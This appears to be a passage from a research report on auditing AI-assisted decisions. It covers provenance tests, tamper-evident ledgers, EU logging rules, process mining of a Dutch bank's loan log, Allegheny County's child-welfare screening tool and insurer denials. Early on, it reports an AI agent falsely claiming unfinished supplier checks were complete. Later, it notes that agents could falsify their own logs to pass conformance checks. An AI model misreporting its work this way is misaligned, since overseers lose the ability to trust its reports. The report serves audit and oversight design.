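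In the first test, the model had to choose actions in five invented office scenarios, three times each. It could draw on 13 records, including valid policies, drafts and expired waivers. With ordinary document retrieval, it chose the right action in all 15 runs but cited records that had no authority over the case in 6 of them. For instance, it justified one harmless change with an exception written for something else. A separate step was then added to decide first which records applied. The wrong citations disappeared when this step ran only on tasks the model had flagged, but remained in 2 of the 15 runs when it ran on every task. The step raised the number of model calls from 30 to 36 when it ran only on flagged tasks, and to 41 when it ran on every task. Salas acknowledges that the benefit may come from the additional step itself and not from keeping a record.

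The second test was about claims of completion. An AI agent had to meet six obligations before approving a new supplier, and the evidence for one of them was invalid. The model had reviewed its plan beforehand, and the plan was correct, but in all three runs it reported the work as complete. MATRIX kept the case open each time. In a follow-up, MATRIX requested the missing evidence, kept the failed attempt on record, and closed the case once valid proof arrived.

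Salas then changed a privacy rule after the work was done. A system without dependency records repeated all six tasks as a precaution in each of three runs, 18 in total. MATRIX repeated only the affected task in each run, 3 in total. Both systems ended with up-to-date results. At the lender, a return to the old threshold of 600 would flag every draft that used 620 for review. The recorded scores would then narrow the list to applicants who scored between 600 and 620.

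A further test removed a policy that the model needed. In 12 attempts, Phi-4 never asked for a person to step in. A fixed rule made it ask every time and raised no false alarms in 120 runs with complete files. Salas also combined the controls in one workflow with limited room for its history. The controls worked in all three runs, but an ordinary summary of the history preserved the current state of the case equally well.

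In the last test, separate AI agents wrote 30 new files without access to the rule for what counts as complete. MATRIX correctly rejected the 23 incomplete files but also rejected the 7 complete ones. After a repair, it accepted only 3 of 20 complete files in a larger set. This failure is probably the most informative result, because Salas had written the earlier scenarios and the rules together. The successes show that software can reliably enforce a written requirement, but it would do the same for a wrong one, such as a lender's demand for a form of income proof that self-employed people never have.

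### A ledger that reveals changes

Provenance records may embarrass the people who keep them. An officer who approved a refusal too quickly, or a model owner who changed a threshold without permission, has a motive to edit the log. Ojewale and colleagues propose a ledger that makes later edits detectable.

It relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of data and that changes completely if the data changes at all. The hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before:

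hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the approval time in case 1107 from 14:32 to 14:52, the entry no longer matches its hash. Recomputing that hash breaks the match with the next entry, and so on to the end of the file. An auditor finds the break by recalculating the hashes from the start.

Someone who controls the whole file could still recompute every later hash or delete the newest entries. The lender can prevent this by having each writer sign their entries or by depositing hashes with an outside party. Ojewale and colleagues suggest both as stronger versions. No chain can show that an entry was false when it was written or that an event was never recorded.

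The ledger also records management decisions alongside technical events, including approvals, waivers of a normal control and formal statements, such as one that a dataset is properly licensed. Each entry lists the decision's owner, the reason for it and the systems it covers. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use the ledger to find out which model version and prompt the chatbot was using and who had approved them, instead of searching configuration files and old emails. The auditor could see whether the credit manager approved the threshold of 620 before or after it took effect. A bank could also require an approval in the ledger before any new version goes live.

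A vendor can take part without opening its logs by publishing a signed reference to an entry, with the model version and a hash. The lender's auditor can then confirm that the two records match. This would help the lender detect an unannounced model update, but the vendor has to agree to publish the reference.

Ojewale and colleagues say their ledger offers "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". They released working software and describe the extra burden as modest, but they give no measurements. They leave to future research how auditors would use such a ledger and whether it changes anyone's behavior.

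Detailed logging might well change the officers' behavior. If a log is detailed enough to reconstruct a review, a manager can also use it to see how many seconds each officer spends on each file. Officers who know this could leave files open longer without reading them, which would make the record less informative. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs must not become an excuse to surveil workers. They recommend storing as little personal content as possible and logging who reads the logs. These protections partly conflict with the audit, because the details of what an officer opened are both the most intrusive and the most useful. A reasonable compromise would be to seal those details and open them only for disputed cases and random samples.

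### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26(6) will require organizations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks will have to keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

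Systems that assess consumers' creditworthiness count as high-risk, so a lender in the EU with a system like the one above would have to comply. Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for credit assessment and other listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which contain both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

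Article 12 doesn't specify most of what the log must contain. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, and those logs must include the people who verified each match. So a lender could probably comply with a log that records the AI system's inputs and outputs in detail but omits what the loan officer saw before approving the refusal.

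## A Dutch bank's loan log: reconstructing how decisions were made

Few organizations have a provenance graph like PROV-AGENT's, but most have software that keeps event logs. Process mining methods use these logs to work out how people and systems actually do their work. Researchers often test these methods on a log that an anonymous Dutch bank released for the Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2017.

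The log contains 31,509 loan applications, 42,995 offers and 1,202,267 events, according to the contest's website, Eindhoven University of Technology's *13th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2017* (2017). The log covers every application filed in 2016 and what happened to it up to early February 2017. *Improving speed and effectiveness of loan processes in a bank* (van der Ham, 2017) counts 17,228 applications that ended in a loan, 3,752 that the bank refused, 10,431 that were cancelled and 98 that were unfinished.

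Each event in the log has a time, an account number, an activity and a stage such as "start", "suspend" or "complete". An activity can be a work item, such as validating documents, or a change in the status of an application or offer. For each application, the log also contains the amount requested, the purpose of the loan, and whether the customer wants new credit or a higher limit. For each offer, it contains the amount, the repayment terms, the monthly cost, the customer's credit score, the employee who made the offer and whether the customer chose it. The log doesn't contain the bank's reasons for refusing anyone, the customers' documents or the credit policy.

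Analysts often use only part of the loan log. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025) tests ways of generating artificial events on a version with 481,708 events and eight activities. That version covers the work items, so someone studying who approved what would need the full log.

### The automated account

The log has 149 accounts, which belong to "employees or systems", and the bank replaced all names with numbers. User_1 is clearly automated. Klijn, Mannhardt and Fahland, in *Analyzing Actor Behavior in Process Executions*, call it "the system resource". According to van der Ham, it receives applications from the website and cancels them if the customer stops responding. It does both in a case that Blevi, Delporte and Robbrecht (2017), in *Process mining on the loan application process of a Dutch Financial Institute*, print in full, and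 which looks like this in shortened form:

| Time (2016) | Account | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 22, 13:34:18 | User_1 | Created and submitted the application |
| Sept. 22, 13:35:26 | User_1 | Set the status to "concept" |
| Sept. 22, 18:54:55 | User_91 | Started completing the application |
| Sept. 22, 19:41:29 | User_91 | Accepted the application |
| Sept. 22, 19:44:51 | User_91 | Created an offer |
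| Sept. 22, 19:46:41 | User_91 | Sent the offer |
| Sept. 26, 12:37:27 | User_132 | Resumed the follow-up call, for 21 seconds |
| Oct. 23, 08:00:46 | User_1 | Cancelled the application and the offer |

The full version has 25 events, and User_1 performed nine of them. User_1's share of the whole log must be smaller, because many applications don't come through the website. Povalyaeva, Khamitov and Fomenko (2017), in *Density Analysis of the Interaction With Clients*, put the website's share at 64%, or about 20,200 applications. If each began with the same six automated events as this application, they would account for about 121,000 events, or 10% of the log. Three automated events for every cancelled application would add at most another 2.6%. By this estimate, User_1 probably performs about a tenth of all events.

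That tenth includes some decisions. The "concept" status follows an automatic first assessment, and Povalyaeva and colleagues explain that a negative result should lead to a refusal. Yet they found that practically every application in the log went on to receive an offer. Blevi and colleagues noticed that refusals came late, after the customer had shown interest in an offer. Either the automatic assessment rejected almost no applications, or the rejected ones never reached the log. An auditor would have to ask the bank which explanation is right, because early automatic refusals would be the clearest case of software deciding alone.

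The cancellations include applications from customers who didn't answer for a month, though analysts of the log usually count them as the customer's choice. No employee made a decision in those cases. Whoever set the one-month limit had authority over the files, but the log doesn't record who that was. The bank probably lost some business because of the limit, since Povalyaeva and colleagues found 333 successful applications in which an employee had sent a new offer after a month without contact.

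### Maps of steps and people

The simplest map of a process is a directly-follows graph. The software sorts each case's events by time, draws an arrow between two activities when one comes immediately after the other, and labels the arrow with how often this happens. Suppose the invented lender has 100 approved drafts, of which 70 went from draft to review to approval and 30 went straight from draft to approval. The graph then has an arrow labeled 70 from draft to review, another labeled 70 from review to approval, and one labeled 30 from draft to approval.

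Maps of real processes have so many paths that analysts hide the rare ones. When van der Ham compared the Dutch bank's process with a log from 2012, the map included all activities but only 1% of the paths. That is fine for an overview, but a path that skips a review is likely to be rare, so an auditor should search the log for it directly.

Applying the same calculation to accounts instead of activities produces a handover-of-work network. The case in the table has three handovers, from User_1 to User_91, then to User_132, and then back to User_1. Across the whole log, User_1 distributes the website's applications among many employees, who pass them to a much smaller group. Two accounts in that group, User_3 and User_5, each handled about 6,000 cases.

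Being busy in the network does not establish that those two people ran the bank's lending, since a busy account may belong to someone with real authority or just to someone who handles the phone calls. About half of User_5's work consisted of follow-up calls, and van der Ham could not tell whether the cases were waiting for these two employees or for the customers.

Molka, Gilani and Zeng counted 2,246 approvals among the 13,087 applications in the bank's 2012 log. An auditor could list the accounts that recorded those approvals to see who used the right to approve. The list would omit employees who had the right but never used it, and managers who told the approvers what to do.

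Analysts can also use a log to date a change in who does what. Klijn and colleagues studied stretches of work in which one employee takes several steps on a case before someone else takes over. In the first half of 2016, one employee typically started validating a customer's documents, and another finished and asked for whatever was missing. After July, many more employees did both parts. The combined task occurred 300 times in cases that ended before July and 3,115 times in cases that started after it.

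Klijn and colleagues report that the change sped up processing by 5% or 13%, depending on the exact sequence of steps, and that declined applications rose by 11%. The log doesn't show why more applications were declined, and the change may not have been the cause. One person now often handled a validation that used to involve two, but a responsibility matrix that lists only "validate application" would look the same before and after. In one of the tasks, though, User_100 kept to the old routine and User_68 moved in the opposite direction from most colleagues.

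### Replaying cases against a model

Conformance checking compares a log with a model of how the process should run. One method, token replay, uses a Petri net as the model. This is a diagram in which each step uses up a token from the place before it and puts a new one in the place after it. If a step happens in the log but its token isn't there, the software adds the token and counts it as missing. Tokens left unused at the end count as remaining.

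Let the model be draft, review, approve, and take a case in which someone skipped the review:

| Replay | Produced | Consumed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin the case | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Approve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End the case | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 1 |

One token remains, because drafting produced a token for the review and the review never used it. Fitness measures how well the case matches the model:

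½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced) = ½(1 − 1/3) + ½(1 − 1/3) = 0.67

A case with all the steps has four tokens produced, four consumed and a fitness of 1.

The fitness of a whole log is calculated by adding up the tokens of all cases. The lender's 100 approved drafts have 370 tokens produced, 370 consumed, 30 missing and 30 remaining, so the fitness is 1 − 30/370, or 0.92. A manager told that the process was 92% compliant would hardly guess that nobody had reviewed 30% of the approvals. The figure would be even higher in a longer process, because every correct step adds tokens and the formula treats a skipped review like any other skipped step.

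High fitness also means little if the model came from the log. Povalyaeva and colleagues achieved 99% agreement between their model and the Dutch log, but they had built the model from that log to describe it. To check whether the bank followed its own credit policy, they would have needed a model based on the policy.

An auditor can test a single safeguard on its own. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) checks the bank's 2012 log against such rules. One rule requires that the account that starts validating an application differ from the account that scheduled the validation. Stricter versions add a time limit of seven days or 24 hours. Another rule requires the same account to start and finish a validation.

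A rule that requires two different accounts to take part in a case stops working as intended once software has an account. At the invented lender, the AI system places a refusal in the queue and an officer opens it. The case passes because two accounts took part, although only one person was involved. Before applying the rule, the auditor has to mark which accounts belong to people.

### When an event concerns more than one thing

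These methods assume that each event belongs to exactly one case. At the Dutch bank, an application can have several offers, so the bank published one file organized by application and another by offer. The offer events appear in both, so simply merging the files would count them twice.

*Multi-Dimensional Event Data in Graph Databases* (2020) avoids this by linking each event in the log to the application, offer, work item and employee it concerns. In one of its examples, User_85 began work on an offer after User_7 had worked on the application. The link between the application and the offer explains why the offer came next, which neither employee's own sequence of work does.

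OCEL 2.0, a 2023 standard for object-centric event logs, provides a common format for such data. An event can refer to any number of objects, and each link can carry a label for the object's role. The format can also store changes in objects' attributes over time and links between objects.

At the invented lender, the approval in case 1107 could link to the application, the refusal text and the officer, with the officer's link labeled "approver". The score threshold could be an object whose value changes from 600 to 620 on a certain date. If the officer selects 40 drafts and clicks once, the log can record a single event linked to all of them. A conventional log would need 40 rows, and an auditor would have to guess from the matching times that they came from one click. The linked log resembles a provenance graph, but analysts use it mainly to look for patterns across thousands of cases.

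Analysts can also apply process mining to AI agents, treating each run as a case and each tool call as an event. An agent may handle the same task differently each time, so the analyst should compare many runs. Token replay could then identify the runs in which a drafter wrote a refusal without opening the bank statements. It would miss such a run if the agent kept its own log and falsely recorded every required step, because that log would have a fitness of 1. The falsified activity logs in OpenAI's evaluations, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, make this a practical concern.

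### Signs that a sign-off is a formality

A reviewer who opens an application for a few seconds may be doing a quick check rather than rubber-stamping it. In an example from Blevi and colleagues, User_133 opened the validation of an application twice on October 12, 2016, the second time for about one second. The next day, User_93 worked on the same validation for 45 minutes. A search for very short reviews would flag User_133, who may only have checked whether the documents had arrived.

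Even estimates of the total time employees spend on a case depend heavily on the method. Van der Ham estimated 78 minutes for a car loan and called this probably too low, because many activities in the log have no recorded start. Blevi and colleagues estimated about 11 days across all loans, roughly 200 times as much. They measured from the start to the end of an employee's turn on a work item, which can include nights and other pauses. To find out how long someone worked on a file, an auditor should add up only the time between each "start" or "resume" and the next "suspend" or "complete".

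The log gives each change in the status of an application or offer a single time stamp. For an approval, it therefore shows when an employee accepted the offer but not how long the employee thought about it beforehand.

Approvals in batches are another possible sign. *Retrieving batch organisation of work insights from event logs* (Martin et al., 2017) presents an algorithm that finds cases an employee processed together. Klijn and colleagues cite work by Pika and others, who found that some of the Dutch bank's employees recorded the acceptance of offers in batches. But other activities kept interrupting these batches, which suggests that each acceptance was part of a longer piece of work. An employee may review ten files carefully and then register all ten results together. To tell this apart from signing in bulk, the auditor needs to check whether the same person worked on each file earlier.

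Reviewers who never send anything back also deserve attention. The Dutch bank called customers about incomplete files in about half of its cases. At that rate, a reviewer would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding nothing missing in 20 files in a row. This assumes that reviewers receive files at random. A colleague or an AI system may have sorted out the incomplete ones beforehand, in which case 20 complete files in a row would mean that the sorting works. The log also has no separate activity for rejecting a colleague's or an AI system's recommendation, which is a much bigger intervention than asking a customer for a payslip.

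### Does the decision follow the score?

Decision mining examines the points where a process can branch, such as lending or refusing. An algorithm compares the cases that took each branch and searches the log for a rule that predicts the outcome. At the invented lender, it might find "refuse if the score is below 620". If the credit policy says that officers weigh each case individually, the auditor has found a difference worth investigating.

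Such a rule can also matter in law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

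The SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) extended this article to credit scores on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, customers could not get an explanation from the lender, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

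The court set no percentage for drawing "strongly" on a score, and an overall rate of agreement would be a poor measure. Suppose a lender refuses all 300 applicants with low scores and, for reasons such as missing collateral, 210 of the 700 with high scores. Its decisions agree with the score in only 790 of 1,000 cases, yet no applicant with a low score got a loan, which is the pattern the German court described. An auditor should therefore calculate the refusal rates for low and high scores separately.

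The Dutch log is poorly suited to this test. It contains credit scores only for offers, and Blevi and colleagues found many of those missing. They filled the gaps with the median and concluded that the score had a significant effect on whether customers signed. If scores were missing mainly for offers that customers turned down, some of that effect could come from the gaps. The log also doesn't contain a threshold, and all of these decisions were made before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

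Even with complete data, agreement with a score doesn't prove deference to it. If 900 of 1,000 applications are clear and 100 are close to the threshold, an officer who never looks at the score could still match it in all the clear cases and half of the close ones, for 95% agreement. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this officer has real authority and happens to share the drafter's views.

The 100 close cases are more informative. Applicants who score 618 and 622 are about equally likely to repay, so an officer who judges the files independently should refuse both groups at about the same rate. If the officer refuses 90% of applicants just below 620 and 10% of those just above, the 80-percentage-point gap is strong evidence that the threshold largely determines the decision. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The lender's change of threshold provides a second test. If officers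 began refusing applicants with scores between 600 and 620 on the day the threshold rose, while similar people kept applying, they were probably following the system.

Both tests need a log that records the score and threshold that applied when the officer decided. They measure the combined effect of everything that changes at the threshold. If a score below 620 also sends the file to the one-click queue with a refusal already drafted, the jump could come from the score, the draft or the queue. Separating them would take an experiment, such as hiding the score from officers in a random sample of files.

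## Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline: how a ranking steers the people who use it

At the invented lender, an auditor can measure how closely officers follow a score by comparing their decisions just above and just below the threshold. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has years of real evidence on the same question from its child-welfare hotline. Since August 2016, the hotline's call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that scores the risk to the children in each report. Screeners and their supervisors still make every decision, but the tool has changed which families they choose for investigation.

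### The score and the protocols

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. For the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect, a screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. The county received 15,768 reports in 2017 and could choose whether to investigate 11,751 of them, according to *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS).

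The AFST combines data from 21 sources, including child protection records, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and bookings at the county jail. It doesn't use race, but the county acknowledges that some of its inputs, such as criminal history, correlate with race. Some inputs probably correlate with income too, because therapy that a family pays for privately doesn't appear in records of publicly funded services.

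The model uses these data to estimate the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that prediction because a new report does not necessarily mean serious abuse. The software converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. If a household has several children, the screener sees only the highest score.

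For some families, the screener sees no number at all. Allegheny County DHS (2024) gives the cutoffs, and Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain who can depart from the default:

| Score and household | What the screener sees | Default | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate | Only a supervisor, by explicit approval |
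| 1–12, with every child 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Don't investigate | The screener, without special approval |
| All others | The score | None | – |

These rules make it easier to add an investigation than to cancel one. The county has also changed the cutoffs. It introduced the low-risk protocol in November 2018 for scores below 10 in households where every child was over 11, and extended it to the current limits in October 2019. As with the lender's threshold, this policy change gave more families a different starting recommendation.

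The county's leaders drove such changes, with input from frontline staff. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that the wider public had little say in the project. The outside stakeholders named in one of the county's evaluations were mostly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations. The county points to six meetings about the project, including three open ones to which it invited more than 30 groups. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, presenters at community meetings explained that the tool used only data the county already owned. That may reassure people about privacy, but it doesn't address who should set the cutoffs.

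The county still uses the tool, according to the Allegheny County DHS webpage *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* reports that Erin Dalton, the department's director, defends it by arguing that nobody should have to make about 15,000 of these decisions a year with very poor information.

### When the software displayed wrong scores

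In the first version, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes displayed a different score from the one the model should have produced. The fault let researchers study how screeners responded to wrong scores, which no ethics board would have let them test deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners did on 11,802 reports where staff had a choice.

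Screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who never see the score, later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that score range. The screeners had apparently noticed real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

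They were less successful with scores that were too high. The first version labeled the riskiest reports "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could still cancel the investigation. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Since they investigated only about 45% of all reports, the false label may have led to some of these investigations. But the wrongly labeled families probably had above-average correct scores too, so the figures don't show how many investigations the label caused.

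The tool changed decisions. Before August 2016, screeners chose to investigate 58% of the reports that would have met the criteria for the label. Afterwards, they chose to investigate 71%. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so the county investigated other families less often. The rate probably stayed the same because the county investigates as many families as it has staff for.

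De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners neither followed the scores blindly nor rejected them outright. However, most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and screeners could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, a question that is more pressing ten years after the launch.

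In interviews for a 2022 study summarized by Allegheny County DHS, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool's score or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to go against it. They didn't know which data the model used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out.

### Comparing workers with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues asked in 2022 what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every child with a high score and nobody else. They compared the racial gap under this imaginary rule with the gap in workers' actual decisions between 2016 and 2018. After they had written the paper, the county told them that its own analysts used a different dataset, and sent them a corrected one. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the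 calculations:

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Workers using the score, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the score, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The much-quoted gaps of 20 and 9 points therefore shrank a little, but the contrast between them remained. In the original data, the score alone predicted outcomes more accurately than the workers did (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the corrected data it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the analysis couldn't determine whether the score or the workers were more accurate.

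The size of the gap also depends on how strict the rule is. The imaginary rule would have investigated 58% of all children in the corrected data, considerably more than the workers did. A stricter rule that investigated only children with the "mandatory" label would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap is 11.7 points, compared with 17.9 under the imaginary rule and 7.1 under the workers' decisions.

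Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the score to work without people. They use 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare decisions made with the tool to earlier decisions made without it. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among families with scores of 18 to 20, it reduced the gap by 6.0 points, or 65%.

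They also report that children benefited. Cases in which staff declined to investigate and a child had to leave home within six months became 22% less common among white families and 11% less common among Black families. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the AFST and still work with the county.

Both sides can be right about race, because workers can moderate a score that is more unequal than their own decisions, and the same score can still make their decisions less unequal than before. The size of the improvement is less certain. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' year-by-year analysis, the overall gap narrowed sharply at first and then widened again, but it stayed narrower among high-risk families. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, which count children instead of reports and end in 2018, the gap fell only from 7.8 points to 7.1.

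Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), conducted by Stanford researchers, compared about 20,000 children reported after the updated tool was in place with 31,000 reported before any tool existed. It found that staff became less likely to investigate lower-risk children and substantially more likely to investigate higher-risk ones. The racial gap in investigations fell by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant, and the later period included the first year of the pandemic. The studies disagree about fairness and accuracy, but those that compare decisions before and after the launch all find that the score changed which families the county investigates.

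### Take it or leave it

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior loses control because they don't know enough about the projects. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that even a well-informed decider can lose control if someone else makes the proposals. They had in mind votes on public spending, such as a school budget that voters can accept or reject but can't amend.

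Suppose a reviewer has to settle a number between 0 and 100. The reviewer's ideal is 50, and if the reviewer rejects the proposal, the number stays at the status quo of 20. The reviewer dislikes every point of distance from 50 equally, in either direction. Since 20 is 30 points away, the reviewer accepts any proposal *x* that is no further off:

|*x* − 50| ≤ |20 − 50| = 30

The reviewer therefore accepts any proposal from 20 to 80. A proposer who wants 75 proposes 75 and gets it, while one who wants 90 proposes 80, the most the reviewer will accept. If the reviewer could amend the proposal, the result would be 50 in both cases.

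The worse it is for the reviewer to reject a proposal, the more power the proposer has. With a status quo of 45, the reviewer accepts only proposals between 45 and 55, but with a status quo of 0, the reviewer accepts anything up to 100. Extra work has the same effect as a bad status quo. If the effort of rejecting a proposal is as bad for the reviewer as 10 points of distance, the acceptable range in the original example widens to between 10 and 90. This applies to an officer who must write a new refusal letter after rejecting the AI system's draft, and to the screener who must do extra work to go against the score.

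In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer has to take the status quo as given, but under the hotline's high-risk protocol the county's leaders have chosen both the recommendation and what happens if the supervisor does nothing. The protocol recommends an investigation, and the county also investigates if the supervisor does nothing.

### Omission, order and defaults

Agenda-setting power can work by leaving items out, ranking them or setting a default. A model from the research organization RAND includes this power among the ways AI could influence decisions.

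Omission is the hardest form of steering to notice. A recruiter who sees only the top 100 of 1,000 applicants can't choose any of the other 900. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has little power to steer by omission, because a screener handles every report regardless of its score. Screeners have more of this power, because investigators never meet the families whose reports screeners reject.

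The order of cases matters when people don't have time to review them all, as happens to the loan officer every day. The county's limited capacity produces a similar effect, although the AFST doesn't arrange calls in a queue. If staff investigate a fixed 45% of reports, a higher score for one family makes an investigation less likely for another.

A default makes one option easier to choose while leaving the others open. In Allegheny County, the racial gap narrowed mainly among the families most likely to fall under the high-risk protocol, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default explains much of that change. They can't be sure, because the protocol also replaces the numerical score with a warning, and either feature could have influenced screeners.

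Bail hearings in Kentucky provide better evidence that recommendations themselves affect decisions. The state's 2011 algorithm gave each defendant up to 24 points and classed those with 5 or fewer as low risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they didn't, and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations protect judges from blame when a decision turns out badly. A supervisor at a child-welfare hotline has at least as much reason to want that protection.

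Scores without a default seem to have less influence. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones, but rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past and lacked information about the family's circumstances.

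Even so, a score can have useful effects without a default. In a field experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomized workers' access to a risk score. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that it also led to fewer hospital stays for children's injuries. But they note that only 4% of the children in Larimer County's system were Black, so the result on race comes from a small group. The Colorado counties differ from Allegheny County in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the default.

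### Why override rates miss this power

In Romer and Rosenthal's example, the reviewer accepts a proposal of 75 every time. The override rate is zero, yet every result is 25 points from what the reviewer wants. An auditor who counted only rejections would conclude that the proposer and the reviewer agreed.

An override log misses even more disagreements when an AI system withholds cases from the person reviewing them. Suppose a system forwards 100 of 1,000 applicants to a recruiter, who rejects 5 of them, for an override rate of 5%. The recruiter would have interviewed 45 of the 900 applicants the system held back. The log leaves out these 45 disagreements, nine times as many as it contains, because the recruiter made no decision about those applicants.

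A high override rate can also be falsely reassuring. Supervisors in Allegheny County canceled about a quarter of the "mandatory" investigations in one early study cited by the county, and about a third in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data. These rates are good evidence that the label didn't bind supervisors, but they cover only the families who had the label, and the county can change which families get it by moving the cutoff.

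### Testing what reviewers never saw

The employer could send the recruiter a random 100 of the 900 applicants held back below the cutoff, mixed in with forwarded ones so that the recruiter can't tell them apart. If the recruiter would interview 5% of the held-back group, the sample will contain about five such people, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Even if the sample contains none, the true share could be as high as 3%, or 27 overlooked applicants, because a sample of this size would miss a 3% share about 5% of the time.

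At a child-welfare hotline, a second screener could review a sample of the reports that the first one turned down, without seeing the score or the earlier decision. This review would have to happen while the county could still act on the result. Visiting randomly chosen families would give better information about the children, but investigations are intrusive, so it makes sense to start with the files.

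On randomly chosen days, the lender could shuffle the applications in the officer's queue and compare the results with those from ranked days. If the officer approves 60% of applications near the top of a ranked queue and 50% of applications with similar scores on shuffled days, the 10-point difference suggests that position influences the decision. Comparing early and late files within a shuffled day would also show whether the officer becomes stricter or more careless when tired. Urgent cases shouldn't wait for an experiment, so a hotline or hospital could shuffle only cases with nearly equal scores.

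For each case, the log should contain the score, the cutoff, the queue position, the default and any option the system produced but didn't display. An auditor could then count how often the drafter generated a smaller loan option and dropped it. Even a complete log would omit options the drafter never produced, so the auditor also needs a list of every answer the credit policy allows, to compare with the answers officers saw.

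The effect of defaults needs a separate test, and Allegheny County's rules provide one. A household with a score of 18 falls under the high-risk protocol if its youngest child is 15, but not if the youngest is 16. If staff investigate households in the first group much more often than those in the second, the protocol is probably responsible, since the scores are equal and the children are nearly the same age. Few households will fit this description, so the county would have to combine several years of data. The test would measure the combined effect of the warning and the default, which the county could separate by continuing to display the number to a random half of screeners.

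## Cigna and UnitedHealth: approval without review

Allegheny County's screeners read each report and could look up a family's records before accepting a score. Patients suing the US health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth allege that software made refusals that company doctors were supposed to make. Both companies deny it. On paper, both approval chains have the same safeguard, that only a doctor can refuse to pay for care on medical grounds.

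### Cigna: 50 claims in ten seconds

In the fall of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organizations that reviewed internal Cigna records, reported in 2023 that the same director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

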